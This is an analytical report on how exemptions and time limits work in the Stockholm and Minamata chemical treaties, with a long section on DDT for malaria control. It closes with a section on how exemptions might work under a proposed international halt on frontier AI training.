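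The MCCP listing also applies only to substances and mixtures with more than 3 per cent MCCPs by weight, so a mixture below that level remains permitted without an exemption or an end date. Several committee members recalled that the parties had chosen this figure to make the amendment easier to ratify. Alaska Community Action on Toxics, a campaign group, wants to lower the threshold to 0.1 per cent, and COP-14 will review it.

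The committee has made more progress on a pharmaceutical exemption that ends in 2036 at the latest, seventeen years after the COP listed PFOA. The exemption covers perfluorooctyl iodide (PFOI), a PFOA-related by-product of fluorochemical manufacturing. One site in Japan produces PFOI, and another converts it into perfluorooctyl bromide (PFOB), which drug companies use to make porous particles for some inhalers.

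The pharmaceutical industry's international federation told the committee that inhaler production uses about 15 tonnes of PFOB a year and releases less than 6 grams of PFOI into the environment. Replacing the particles altogether would require more clinical trials and regulatory approvals. The industry is testing other processes and expects to know more by the next review.

These are good reasons for allowing more than five years, but nearly all the evidence came from two industry associations, and some basic facts were unclear. Seven parties had registered for the exemption, apparently as importers. The Chinese member, Xuezhi Xiao, had found conflicting indications about whether anyone in China produced PFOI.

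The committee asked for more information by 5 December 2025. The review is on the agenda for its September 2026 meeting, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's preview, *22nd Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee*. A COP decision available on InforMEA requires the committee to report to COP-13, which will also consider when to hold later reviews. COP-13 will meet in 2027, according to the Geneva Environment Network's *Briefing on the 2027 Meetings of the conferences of the Parties*.

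Older flame retardants show the harm a long exemption can do. In 2009 the COP listed two groups of brominated diphenyl ethers but let registered parties recycle products containing them. IPEN's *Quick Views for the Conferences of the Parties* (2025) criticises the COP for not requiring any means of identifying these products. Developing countries now have large stocks of them, mainly because of exports, and the chemicals have spread widely through recycled plastic. In 2025 the COP encouraged the registered parties to stop this recycling as soon as possible, and by 2030 at the latest.

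IPEN wants the COP to limit each exemption to five years at first, and to schedule an evaluation before any exemption continues. This would bring exemptions for long-lived equipment back under the extension procedure. The COPs have granted every extension request they have decided, so the change might produce better evidence without ending many uses sooner.

### Exemptions added at the COP

Chlorpyrifos is an insecticide that can harm children's developing brains. The POPRC recommended listing it in 2024, after considering which uses had workable alternatives. At the COP the following spring, governments asked for many exemptions that the committee had not recommended.

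The negotiating group first established that nobody wanted a general exemption for farming, then began narrowing the list to particular combinations of crop and pest. Parties kept proposing other uses. The final decision, adopted on 4 May 2025, exempts the crop and pest combinations, locust and leaf-cutting ant control on farms, tick control on cattle, and the protection of building foundations against borers and termites.

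*Ominous exemptions*, an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, reports that India was among the countries that asked for more exemptions for chlorpyrifos on grounds of food security. Others argued that they had no alternatives proven to work in their conditions. IPEN countered that alternatives exist for every use and that more than 50 countries, with widely varying climates, had banned chlorpyrifos fully or partially. Those bans are strong evidence that most farmers can manage without it, but weaker evidence that any particular pest can be controlled without it, because the partial bans may have spared the most difficult uses.

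The five-year limit normally still applies to an exemption added at the COP. But adding exemptions there admits uses that the experts might have rejected, and a party's need may get its first outside check only if the party requests an extension.

The record on endosulfan, another insecticide, is somewhat reassuring, because no party asked to extend its exemption. But chlorpyrifos exemptions could end much later in countries such as India that accept each listing separately.

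At the same meeting, governments requested unreviewed exemptions for MCCPs. One delegate told the Earth Negotiations Bulletin that the requests had "bypassed rigorous review by POPRC". In the closing session, the EU asked parties not to do this again, although it had sought defence exemptions for MCCPs.

### Reopening a finished listing

UV-328 protects plastics and paints from sunlight. After Switzerland proposed a ban in 2020, the POPs Review Committee's *UV 328 Risk Management Evaluation* recommended one exemption, for spare parts for older vehicles. The COP listed the chemical in 2023 with exemptions in five sectors, including medical devices and photography but not aviation.

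The aviation industry could have asked for an exemption during the POPRC's review, but its association assured the committee that the industry was already switching to alternatives in its water-sealing tapes and adhesives. The association was wrong, and after the COP had agreed on the ban, UV-328 turned up in these products, affecting nearly 4,000 aircraft bound for more than 60 countries.

Each aircraft contained only 8 or 9 grams of UV-328, in tape and glue. That came to about 35 kilograms in all, while world production exceeded 1,000 tonnes a year. But the convention's rules made no exception for this small amount, so countries risked breaking them by accepting new aircraft. Several parties had therefore opted out of the UV-328 listing entirely, which left them free to use the chemical in paints and plastics too.

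Ethiopia proposed a new exemption at COP-12 in 2025. The COP had amended listings before, such as the PFOS listing in 2019, but never to add an exemption.

IPEN argued that doing so would show that no listing was final and would disadvantage companies that had already paid for safer alternatives. In a joint submission with Alaska Community Action on Toxics, IPEN (2025) added that no company had applied for authorisation to use UV-328 in the European Economic Area since the EU began requiring it. European manufacturers may not have needed the chemical, or they may not have known that their suppliers were using it, which would fit the aviation industry's mistake.

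Krishnamurthy (2025) interviewed Giulia Carlini, a lawyer at the Center for International Environmental Law, during the meeting for *New proposal to add exemptions for a banned hazardous chemical*. Carlini feared that governments would try to reopen other bans, and she saw the airlines' economic interests behind the proposal. The airlines did have such interests, but governments waiting for aircraft also faced a real legal problem.

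On 9 May 2025 the COP adopted two linked decisions. One of them, SC-12/14, amends the Stockholm Convention to allow UV-328 in certain tapes, adhesives and coatings on aircraft. The Dutch government published the amendment in its official treaty series, the Tractatenblad, under the title *Verdrag van Stockholm inzake persistente organische verontreinigende stoffen* (2026). The exemption covers use but not production, and it expires no later than the end of 2030. Since the amendment could not take effect before 2026, the exemption will last less than five years. The fixed end date also seems to rule out an extension.

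The COP asked parties using the exemption to report every year on quantities, applications and progress towards phasing it out, as far as feasible. Most exemption holders provide less information than this.

The COP also "strongly urges" parties not to use the amendment procedure again to add exemptions for chemicals that it and the POPRC have already considered. This request has no legal force, and any party can still propose such an amendment. The parties described the situation as extraordinary, but the next government that wants an exemption for an overlooked use will probably describe its situation the same way.

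It is unclear how closely the POPRC will monitor the exemption. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the COP asked the committee to assess the annual reports and present its findings to COP-13. In autumn 2025, however, the Kenyan member, John Mumbo, asked whether the committee would discuss the exemption, and the chair, Peter Dawson, replied that the COP had given it no mandate to do so. Dawson may have meant only that the committee could not reconsider whether the exemption was justified. The preview of the September 2026 meeting does not mention UV-328, but it may not list every item.

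### Declining to accept an amendment

A government that does not want a ban can reject the amendment, and about twenty countries need only leave it unratified. India joined those countries with a declaration on 28 March 2006. According to Down To Earth, India implemented its first eliminations only in 2021, for seven of the 33 chemicals in Annex A.

This route is the most permissive. India does not have to register for an exemption, give reasons or meet a deadline for the chemicals it has not accepted, and the other parties cannot vote to end its freedom to use them. It could even take part in negotiating the exemptions for chlorpyrifos without committing itself to the ban.

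India does not necessarily still use the other 26 chemicals. A government can ban a pesticide at home without accepting the international listing, and some of the chemicals may never have been used much there. Staying out also restricts a country's imports, because Article 3 of the convention treats it as a non-party for any chemical whose listing it has not accepted, and parties may export that chemical to non-parties only under stricter conditions.

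Parties that accept a ban can also be slow to act on it. The Stockholm Convention requires each party to submit a plan for carrying out its obligations and to update it for newly listed chemicals. IPEN reports that 87 per cent of parties had still not submitted plans for the chemicals listed in 2019, and 37 per cent had not done so for those listed in 2009.

### Bans that depend on a later judgement

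The Minamata Convention sets no year for ending the use of mercury to make vinyl chloride, the raw material for PVC. Parties must end this use five years after the COP establishes that mercury-free catalysts are technically and economically feasible. Until then, they must reduce the amount of mercury they use but do not need an exemption to continue.

At COP-6 in November 2025, the EU, Norway and the United States proposed that the COP declare the alternatives feasible. Supporters included the African Group, Switzerland, Thailand and Iran. China argued that feasibility was still highly uncertain and, with India's support, asked for further discussion.

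A working group spent the week on the question. Ripley and colleagues report that one party, unnamed but evidently China, refused to accept the evidence and wanted a report on the criteria for judging feasibility. Other delegates objected that the convention did not call for such a report and that asking for one could set a dangerous precedent. The COP had already carried the question over from COP-5. It recorded that it had not reached consensus and deferred the question again, to COP-7.

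If COP-7 makes the finding in 2027, parties can still use mercury until 2032. Each further postponement to the next COP would add about two years. No party has to defend an extension request in the meantime, and the country that doubts the alternatives can prevent the five years from starting.

A condition like this does not always prevent a decision. In 2023 the parties agreed that sodium and potassium methylate and ethylate, another group of industrial chemicals, could feasibly be made without mercury.

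Supporters of a vinyl chloride phase-out could instead propose an amendment with a fixed date, and a three-fourths majority could adopt it. But China could reject the amendment, as it rejected the 2023 additions to the product list. A feasibility finding would bind China without further consent, because China accepted the condition when it joined. This is probably why the finding matters so much to both sides.

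Dental amalgam has a fixed phase-out date, but a single party delayed it. The African Group and many others wanted to end its manufacture and trade by 2030, while the United Kingdom, Iran and Singapore were concerned about the cost to their national dental services. According to Ripley and colleagues, all but two parties in the working group called for 2030. One wanted no date and eventually gave way. The other insisted on 2034, and the rest accepted it, which gave every party four more years, including those that had not wanted them.

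The exception for patients' needs has no end date, and governments do not have to register for it or seek renewal. It may be narrow, depending on how dentists in each country interpret it. Manufacturers and traders will also have to keep supplying those dentists with enough amalgam after 2034. The COP asked the secretariat to revise the national reporting form to reflect the new rules, and countries' reports could eventually show how much they rely on the exception.

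### The argument over exemptions

Critics argue that exemptions undo decisions made on scientific grounds. According to Down To Earth's summary of a 2023 analysis, IPEN counted 18 chemicals or groups added to Annex A between 2001 and 2011 but only eight between 2012 and 2022, and found more exemptions in the second period.

The first total appears to include the nine Annex A chemicals in the original treaty, so the pace of new listings probably changed little. The growth in exemptions is more significant, but it partly reflects which chemicals were listed. Industry had already stopped using most of the original substances by the time governments banned them, whereas MCCPs are in products from window frames to ammunition.

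Some experts share the critics' concern. At the autumn 2025 meeting, Nosiku Munyinda, the Zambian member, and an observer from South Africa suggested many of the exemptions added at the COP were unjustified. The observer wanted applicants to show they had assessed several alternatives. South Africa had itself banned chlorpyrifos, according to a notice from its Department of Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment.

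Others replied that the expert review misses real needs. Timo Seppälä, the Finnish member, noted that several countries had examined their uses of a chemical only after the committee had finished its work, and that some sectors, such as defence, had not supplied information. Joswa Aoudou of Cameroon welcomed the COP's flexibility and said the committee had disregarded some proposed exemptions in 2024 despite the evidence for them. His objection was to how the experts had weighed the evidence, so more information might not have settled it.

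The other argument for flexibility is that it keeps countries inside the ban. UV-328 is the best evidence for this, because several parties had already opted out of the whole listing over a minor use in aircraft, but the new exemption would restore the ban in those countries only if they reversed that decision. The argument is weaker for chlorpyrifos, because India and the other countries that accept each listing separately can stay outside the ban however many exemptions it contains.

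Governments and the POPRC are trying to get better information earlier. In 2025 the committee adopted a decision on improving the data it collects about uses and alternatives. The British government invited comments on how the committee gathers evidence and involves outsiders, in a consultation described in its *Summary of responses and government response*.

Better consultation may not help much while companies have little reason to take part. A company that discloses a use during the review invites experts to look for alternatives. A company can instead stay silent and ask its government to seek an exemption at the COP, where delegates have less time and fewer specialists. IPEN wants companies to be required to prove that they cannot replace the chemical and to say when they will stop selling it. This would give them more reason to come forward if the COP also rejected late requests. In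 2025 the COP narrowed some late requests but granted many.

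## DDT for malaria control: regular review without an expiry date

The Stockholm Convention's permission to use DDT against malaria has no expiry date, so governments have never renewed it. It is an acceptable purpose, which lasts until the parties amend the treaty to end it. The COP reviews the need for DDT about every two years, but these reviews do not renew the permission. If a review ended in deadlock or never took place, countries could go on spraying as before.

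Malaria programmes use DDT for indoor residual spraying. Workers coat the inside walls and ceilings of homes with insecticide, which kills the mosquitoes that rest there. DDT is cheap and stays effective on a wall for a long time.

### What Part II of Annex B requires

The rules are in Part II of the Stockholm Convention's Annex B. A party that intends to produce or use DDT must notify the secretariat, which adds the party to a public DDT Register. The party may use DDT only against insects that spread disease, and only when it has no safe, effective and affordable alternative locally. It must also follow the recommendations of the World Health Organization (WHO).

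Each government judges for itself whether it meets the condition about alternatives. The WHO considers DDT a last resort and expects a government to analyse every other option first, according to *DDT* (2025), a review by van den Berg, Amwele and colleagues, most of whom belong to the convention's DDT expert group. The treaty does not require anyone to check that analysis before spraying starts.

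Unlike the register for specific exemptions, the DDT Register never closes to new entries. A party that decides it needs DDT can notify the secretariat, which must add its name "forthwith". Zimbabwe joined in 2018 and the Federated States of Micronesia in 2020. A country that withdraws can presumably return on the same terms, and the permission to use DDT would remain in force even if no country were registered.

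Each party that uses DDT must report every three years on how much it used, under what conditions, and how that use fits its disease control strategy. The current round comes sooner than the treaty requires, as the Stockholm Convention's *DDT Questionnaires* page asks for reports on 2024 and 2025 by 30 June 2026. But the system has gaps. The Gambia, for example, reported using DDT from 2009 to 2011 although it had never joined the register.

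The COP must evaluate the continued need for DDT at least every three years, in consultation with the WHO. It has to consider how much DDT countries produce and use, what alternatives they have, and whether they are becoming better able to switch. Part II of Annex B also gives the aim of "reducing and ultimately eliminating" the use of DDT, but it attaches no consequence to the evaluation. Annex B would still permit DDT even if the COP concluded that nobody needed it any more, although a government that kept spraying would find it harder to argue that it had no alternative, and other parties might accuse it of breaking the conditions of use.

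Even if an amendment to remove the permission passed, it might change little. It would not bind India, the only country that still makes DDT, unless India consented, and other countries that use DDT could reject it.

The COP's main adviser is the DDT expert group, established in 2005, which normally meets every two years. The COP chooses which countries nominate the group's members, and in both 2011 and 2015 it chose India and South Africa, among others, both of which use DDT. Africa Fighting Malaria, a campaign group that favours DDT, welcomed South Africa's place in 2011 and wanted it to nominate somebody with long experience of spraying DDT. People who have run malaria programmes have practical knowledge that chemists lack, but the arrangement also gives governments that use DDT a say in judging their own need for it. The expert group has nevertheless advised that only a few settings still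 justify DDT.

### The permission that did expire

The original treaty also allowed factories to convert DDT into dicofol, a pesticide that kills mites on cotton and fruit, under the time-limited specific exemption that lapsed in May 2009.

Factories could nevertheless keep making dicofol from DDT for another eleven years. A note in Annex B, like the one in Annex A that covers hexachlorobenzene, lets a party use a listed chemical as an intermediate in a closed system, from which very little escapes. The party only has to notify the secretariat. The permission lasts ten years, and a new notification adds ten more unless the COP reviews the use and decides otherwise. Extensions therefore happen by default, unlike those for specific exemptions.

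The Stockholm Convention's *Notifications of production and use of chemicals as closed-system site-limited intermediates* lists three countries that used this route for DDT:

- China produced and used 3,000 to 4,000 tonnes of DDT a year, about 80 per cent of it for dicofol. Only about 40 per cent of the dicofol came from plants that piped the DDT directly from one stage to the next, so it is doubtful whether the rest met the closed-system condition. China withdrew its notification in June 2014.
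- Brazil had a plant that could make 200 kilograms of dicofol a day but had made none in 2003 or 2004. Its permission ended in September 2014, after ten years.
- India used 150 tonnes of DDT a year. It sent a new notification in March 2014, and the COP noted the following year, in a decision on InforMEA, that this extended the permission to May 2024.

India's permission ended early because of a decision about dicofol. The note covers an intermediate only if the product made from it does not have the characteristics of a persistent organic pollutant, and the EU had proposed listing dicofol as one. In October 2013, India's member of the POPRC blocked the first attempt to start a risk profile, arguing that dicofol met none of the screening criteria, according to AgroPages' *Stockholm Convention failed to reach consensus on the listing of dicofol* (2013). Five months later, India notified the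 secretariat that it wanted ten more years.

The committee eventually recommended a ban. In 2019 the COP listed dicofol in Annex A with no exemptions. In a separate decision, it ended the permission to use DDT as an intermediate after 15 December 2020. Both decisions are on InforMEA. India can decline new listings, but the note was part of the treaty it originally joined, which is probably why the COP could end this permission without India's ratification.

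The largest user of DDT for making dicofol withdrew voluntarily, and India stopped being eligible when the parties banned dicofol itself, so the expiry date alone did not end this use.

### How the COP's findings changed

The first COPs mostly set up how reviews would work. In 2005, COP-1 provided for the evaluation, and in 2007, COP-3 adopted a reporting and assessment process that later decisions still use. From 2011, the COP's conclusions gradually narrowed.

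| COP | What it concluded about DDT | Uses covered |
|---|---|---|
| COP-5, 2011 | Countries relying on it "may need to continue such use" until alternatives are available | All disease control |
| COP-7, 2015 | Countries "may need DDT for such uses in specific settings" | Indoor spraying against disease |
| COP-8, 2017 | Countries "may need DDT for that purpose in specific settings" | Indoor spraying against disease |
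| COP-12, 2025 | Continued need is "justified only in a few specific settings" | Malaria control |

The main dispute over a deadline took place at COP-5. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 25–29 April 2011* (2011) records that Switzerland proposed phasing out DDT by 2020, with a review in 2019. The next day the EU circulated a draft under which COP-6 would evaluate the need for DDT and agree on a feasible phase-out date. India replied that the meeting could not agree even to discuss a phase-out. South Africa, Uganda, Zambia, Nigeria, Namibia and the African Group also had concerns, and several argued that work on alternatives had to come first. The EU agreed in a small drafting group to delete the deadline.

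The parties then argued about money. The African Group wanted the convention to continue supporting a global alliance for developing alternatives to DDT, but the EU pointed out that the convention had no funds for it. India called it unrealistic to set ambitious targets and then withhold the money needed to reach them. This complaint was fair, although India had also opposed the target. In the end the parties asked the UN Environment Programme to take over the alliance.

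*AFM Observations on the 5th Conference of Parties of the Stockholm Convention*, Africa Fighting Malaria's account of the meeting, claims that the WHO opposed any timeline and that the convention excludes one. In the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's more cautious account, the WHO said that the choice of insecticide must depend on technical, biological and epidemiological factors, and that mosquitoes were becoming resistant to pyrethroids, the main alternative. The claim that the convention excludes a timeline is wrong. Part II sets no date, but its stated aim is elimination, and the parties are free to agree on a date. A date in an ordinary COP decision would probably have been only a political target.

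India opposed the 2020 date two years later, around the time of COP-6, according to a May 2013 headline on Down To Earth's *Conference of the Parties (CoP) to the Stockholm Convention* page.

In 2015, COP-7 narrowed the conclusion on the need for DDT but set no deadline. In its decision, published on InforMEA, it concluded that countries "may need" DDT only for indoor spraying in particular settings that still lacked safe, effective and affordable alternatives. It applied the same test separately to leishmaniasis, a disease spread by sandflies. The 2017 decision, also on InforMEA, kept almost the same conclusion and urged parties to consult the WHO before considering DDT against insects that carry arboviruses, such as dengue and Zika.

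In 2021, COP-10 asked the expert group to consult each country on the register about phasing out DDT, and the consultations started in 2022. Van den Berg and colleagues think that DDT use could have fallen faster if such support had come earlier. Most of them sit on the expert group that runs the consultations, so they are not neutral judges of how well these work. Five countries have withdrawn from the register since the consultations started: Madagascar, the Marshall Islands, Mozambique, Venezuela and Yemen. These withdrawals did not reduce DDT use, because Mozambique had last used DDT in 2015, Madagascar in 2004 and the other three before that.

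At COP-12 in 2025, many countries, particularly in Africa, said they still needed DDT and could not phase it out by 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Only three countries had used any in 2023, so most of the speakers were probably defending an option they were not using. In a decision adopted the same day, the COP found that the continued need for DDT against malaria was justified only in "a few specific settings", and scheduled another evaluation for COP-13.

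This wording is much stronger than in 2011, when any country relying on DDT could cite the COP's conclusion in its defence. Such a country would now have to explain why it was one of the few. But the decision does not name the settings or amend Annex B, so a government may still lawfully register to use DDT against any insect-borne disease.

### Production and use since 2004

Van den Berg and colleagues compiled figures from national reports and WHO data. All quantities are in tonnes of active ingredient, meaning the insecticide without the powder or liquid that carries it.

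| Year | World production for disease control | World use for disease control |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 6,269 | – |
| 2008 | – | 6,170 |
| 2009 | 3,000–4,000 | 3,441 |
| 2023 | 309 | 369 |

DDT production stayed between 3,000 and 4,000 tonnes a year from 2009 to 2015, then fell steadily. Use was 94 per cent lower in 2023 than in 2008. In 2023, countries used 60 tonnes more than India produced, so some of the DDT must have come from older stocks.

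The sudden drop between 2008 and 2009 may partly reflect a change in data source, because the figures up to 2008 come from the WHO and later ones from the expert group. But at least part of the drop was real. Ethiopia used 1,445 tonnes in 2008, almost a quarter of the world total, and switched to another insecticide in 2009. That switch could account for as much as half of the drop.

Most of the decline since 2015 took place in India, which was by far the largest user. Use in the other countries has been much lower but fairly constant. World use will therefore probably level off above zero once India stops.

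India is also the only producer. China made DDT for disease control until some time before 2008 and used about 300 tonnes a year on average, according to the Stockholm Convention's list of withdrawals. India's manufacturer is HIL (India) Limited, a government-owned company formerly called Hindustan Insecticides. It closed one of its two DDT sites in 2018 and now makes DDT only at Rasayani, in Maharashtra. Africa Fighting Malaria reported in 2011 that southern African countries had decided to make their own DDT, but India was still the sole producer in 2023.

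Indian law allowed the public health programme to use up to 10,000 tonnes of DDT a year, or more in a major epidemic, according to *Listado de pesticidas prohibidos India* (2024), a copy of India's list of restricted pesticides from the Chilean food industry group Chilealimentos. The world used much less than that even in 2008, so the limit can't have done much to reduce Indian use.

India told the expert group that it had stopped producing DDT for domestic use in mid-2024 and would stop using it from April 2025. It still produces DDT for export to countries including South Africa and Zimbabwe. The reports due in June 2026 should show whether India stopped using DDT.

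Twenty-one countries have joined the DDT Register and eight have withdrawn. The table, based on van den Berg and colleagues, shows the 13 that remained in 2025.

| Country | Joined | Last reported use | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2006 | 2023, continuing | End domestic use in 2025 |
| South Africa | 2004 | 2023, continuing | Switch when alternatives are affordable and available |
| Zimbabwe | 2018 | 2023, continuing | Keep DDT as the last option |
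| Namibia | 2009 | 2020 | No plan to use it again |
| Zambia | 2008 | 2020 | No plan to use it again |
| Botswana | 2004 | 2018 | Formal decision pending |
| Eswatini | 2006 | 2015 | Keep it for emergencies |
| Eritrea | 2010 | 2012 | Unknown |
| Mauritius | 2007 | 2010 | Considering withdrawal |
| Ethiopia | 2006 | 2009 | Withdraw |
| Uganda | 2008 | 2008 | Keep it as a last resort |
| Senegal | 2006 | Before 2004 | Decision on withdrawal pending |
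| Micronesia | 2020 | Before 2004 | Unknown |

Zimbabwe used an average of 158 tonnes of DDT a year from 2018 to 2023. If it used about that much in 2023, it accounted for more than 40 per cent of the world total.

### Why most countries stopped and some did not

Resistance is the clearest reason countries have stopped using DDT. Ethiopia gave it up after its main malaria mosquito became resistant, and India stopped using it against sandflies in 2016 for the same reason. Namibia turned to other insecticides as resistance appeared from 2020 onward. These governments would have had good reason to switch under any treaty, because DDT was failing.

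But resistance to other insecticides can also keep DDT in use. Programmes try to slow resistance by rotating insecticides that kill in different ways, or by using different ones in neighbouring areas. South Africa and Zimbabwe use DDT this way because mosquitoes in southern Africa have mostly remained susceptible to it. The strategy does not work where mosquitoes are resistant to both DDT and pyrethroids, and resistance to DDT is starting to emerge in the region.

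South Africa has a particular reason to be careful about giving up DDT. It replaced DDT with pyrethroids in 1996, and pyrethroid-resistant *Anopheles funestus* mosquitoes then reappeared in KwaZulu-Natal. The country recorded more than 60,000 malaria cases in 2000, several times as many as in the mid-1990s, and the government brought DDT back that year. Cases fell sharply afterwards, but DDT was not the only reason, since KwaZulu-Natal also introduced a more effective malaria drug in 2001.

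The episode affected its neighbours' thinking too. Botswana had also moved from DDT to pyrethroids, in 1998, partly because it could not get good-quality DDT and partly because people complained about stains on their walls. When it joined the Stockholm Convention's *Acceptable Purposes* register in 2004, it explained in its entry that it would return to DDT if *Anopheles funestus* invaded, since that species was then susceptible only to DDT. Botswana later used DDT again, most recently in 2018.

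The case for DDT in 2000 depended on there being few alternatives, and there are now more. Before 2017, the WHO had approved only two classes of insecticide for indoor spraying under its current product assessments. It has since approved several more, and the number of approved products rose from 15 in 2004 to 29 in 2024. Bed nets have also improved. By 2024, 77 per cent of the nets delivered worldwide contained a second insecticide or an ingredient that helps overcome resistance to pyrethroids.

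Cost is now the main obstacle to replacing DDT. The newest spraying insecticides cost 2.2 to 4.3 times as much, but a spraying programme also has to pay for workers, transport and equipment. In 13 African countries where the United States funded spraying, insecticide made up only about a quarter of the total cost of $7.69 per person protected each year. Van den Berg and colleagues calculate that using the latest insecticides instead of DDT adds 16 to 24 per cent to the total cost, or roughly $1.05 to $1.50 per person.

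That extra cost is small for rich countries, but it recurs every year. South Africa funds its spraying entirely from its own budget, so spraying competes with other health programmes for money. Worldwide, governments and donors spent $4 billion on malaria in 2023, less than half of the estimated $8.3 billion needed, and the United States cut its aid in 2025. The extra cost of the newer insecticides may be overstated in some places, because they last longer and can save a round of spraying where the malaria season is long. Nobody has published a full comparison that includes DDT's indirect costs, such as damage to health and the environment.

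Price is only part of the explanation, because some countries are also slow to register new insecticides or arrange supplies. South Africa mentioned the complexity of buying them as well as the expense. The secretariat's page for the BRS Conventions' *Collective Action against DDT* describes a June 2024 meeting at which delegates from ten countries discussed these problems. The resulting recommendations included stronger political commitment and better coordination between ministries. Coordination matters because a malaria programme may be ready to switch while the finance or agriculture ministry has other priorities.

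Domestic production probably helped keep DDT in use in India. The government owned the manufacturer, HIL, used most of the product and opposed a deadline in 2011 and 2013. India also had a real malaria problem, so the government's industrial interest is hard to separate from its health policy. When India wound down production, the Global Environment Facility, an international fund, helped HIL move into bed nets and a bacterial insecticide that kills mosquito larvae, which gave the company less reason to defend DDT.

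Some of the fall in DDT use reflects a general decline in indoor spraying, which protected 5.3 per cent of people at risk of malaria in 2010 but only 1.6 per cent in 2023, mostly because costs rose and budgets did not. Better nets may have made up for this in many places. But where a programme stopped using DDT because it could not afford any spraying, the fall in DDT use is not a public health success.

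### The health case on each side

The case for DDT depends on how many more people would die if the few remaining users switched to something else, but no reliable estimate seems to exist. Supporters often cite the total number of malaria deaths instead, which WHO estimates was about 597,000 in 2023.

The cost figures suggest that a programme with a fixed budget could protect roughly 14 to 20 per cent fewer people if it replaced DDT with the newest insecticides, or 140,000 to 200,000 fewer for every million it protects now. Extra funding of $1.05 million to $1.50 million a year would prevent that loss. The best health argument for DDT, that replacing it would leave fewer people protected, is therefore also an argument for funding its replacement. It remains a good argument for keeping DDT where the health minister has not received that funding.

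The case against DDT depends more on exposure in sprayed homes than on the total amount used worldwide. In 2011 the WHO found that exposure in some areas exceeded levels of potential concern, particularly for unborn children, breastfed infants and spray workers. Its cancer agency classified DDT as probably carcinogenic to humans in 2015. In Limpopo, South Africa, researchers led by Riana Bornman examined 3,310 newborn boys and found that about 11 per cent had malformations of the genitals or urinary tract. The odds were about a third higher if the mother lived in a sprayed village. The study cannot prove that DDT was the cause, because sprayed and unsprayed villages may have differed in other ways.

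DDT levels in air and in human milk or blood fell between 2000 and 2019, according to global monitoring. Families whose walls are sprayed bear most of the remaining risk, and they are also the people DDT protects from malaria. In most other uses of listed chemicals, a company benefits while people elsewhere are exposed to the pollution.

Van den Berg and colleagues note that researchers know far less about the harms of the latest replacement insecticides than about those of DDT, and that many countries have no good way to dispose of worn-out nets. This is a reason to study the alternatives, but not a strong reason to prefer DDT, whose dangers are well established.

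### Reserve, phase-out or entrenchment

The world is slowly phasing out DDT. Its use has fallen by 94 per cent, so it is not entrenched in any ordinary sense. The legal permission to use it is much more secure, because nothing in the present rules will end that permission, even after the last country has stopped spraying.

The formal reviews explain only part of the decline in DDT use. Mosquito resistance drove several of the largest changes, and India's decisions account for most of the recent fall. The convention probably helped more through funding for alternatives and, later, through talks with each country about its particular difficulties. The reviews did keep DDT on the agenda and produce better data, which made it harder to claim that everyone still needed it.

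South Africa can reasonably claim that its need for DDT is temporary. It uses DDT on particular kinds of building, has tested alternatives with promising results and says it intends to stop. Its experience of switching too early is relevant, although it now has far more insecticides to choose from than it did in 1996. Its position is weaker because it has set no date for stopping, and a promise to stop "as soon as possible" could be delayed for as long as the budget problem lasts.

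Zimbabwe's use of DDT is closer to being entrenched. Van den Berg and colleagues list it among the countries not planning to phase out DDT, and its promise to make DDT the last option depends on what the alternatives cost. Nobody can require it to produce a plan. If DDT fell under the rules for specific exemptions, Zimbabwe would have to justify its need to the COP every five years and could be refused.

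The countries that no longer spray DDT remain on the register so that they can use it in reserve. This can be a sensible precaution against an outbreak. But Uganda has no DDT in stock, and Mauritius, which has eliminated malaria, keeps five tonnes that may have lost some potency. Ethiopia and Eswatini have obsolete stocks that need safe disposal. A reserve is useful only if a country has an insecticide that works and people trained to spray it, and being on the register doesn't guarantee either.

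An expiry date from the start would have been risky. If the ordinary five-year limit had applied, permission to use DDT would have ended in 2009, when countries were still using more than 3,000 tonnes a year and had few other insecticides. A single objection could have blocked an extension during an epidemic. Several governments might have refused to join the convention on those terms.

The argument is weaker now that so few countries use DDT. The COP could convert the permission into a time-limited exemption, as it did for two uses of PFOS in 2019, and keep a reserve for emergencies. South Africa and Zimbabwe would then have to say how much longer they needed DDT, and donors would know when they had to have replacements ready. Countries that use DDT could still reject such an amendment.

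India has asked for clear guidance on how long to keep its last DDT plant open for export. The plant is an obvious candidate for closure because it supplies only a few hundred tonnes a year to a handful of African countries. If it closes before those countries can afford to switch to alternatives, they will lose their supply while the treaty still allows them to use DDT.

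## Applying these rules to exemptions from a halt on frontier AI training

Governments have not agreed to halt the training of frontier (the most capable) AI models, but the idea has reached mainstream politics. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI said that AI development needed to slow down, according to Huamani and Chan's *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Competition, the profit motive and opposition from President Donald Trump were obstacles to a slowdown. The same month, US Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

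A halt would probably need exemptions, such as for medical research. The published proposals cover who could exempt a training run, but hardly cover when the exemption would end.

### Permitted runs in the published proposals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligence as a likely cause of human extinction, has published a detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. It would ban any run above 10^24 FLOP and allow runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The ban would start well below the current frontier, since developers had already trained about 30 models with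 more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

Article IV of the draft would let a new Coalition Technical Body authorise "specific carveouts for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology" and anything else its Director-General deems safe. A carve-out could let a developer exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption of approval for smaller runs. The United States and China, the initial members of the Executive Council, could each veto a carve-out.

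The clause sets no end date or renewal procedure. A conference would review the whole agreement every three years, but a carve-out would not depend on the result. The technical body could presumably withdraw a carve-out, but each council member can veto the body's decisions, so the country that benefited could apparently block the withdrawal.

Under the draft, the Director-General could change the training limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would expire automatically after 30 days without the council's approval. The council needs consensus for its own decisions, and "if consensus cannot be reached, the proposed changes are not adopted". An emergency tightening of the rules would therefore end by default, while an exception to them would continue.

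An earlier version of the clause, *Article IV* on the website If Anyone Builds It, required a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council for a carve-out. It also treated a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP as approved if, within 30 days, the treaty's agency neither answered nor gave notice that it needed longer. The later draft removed that default, so a run can no longer be approved because inspectors were too busy to answer.

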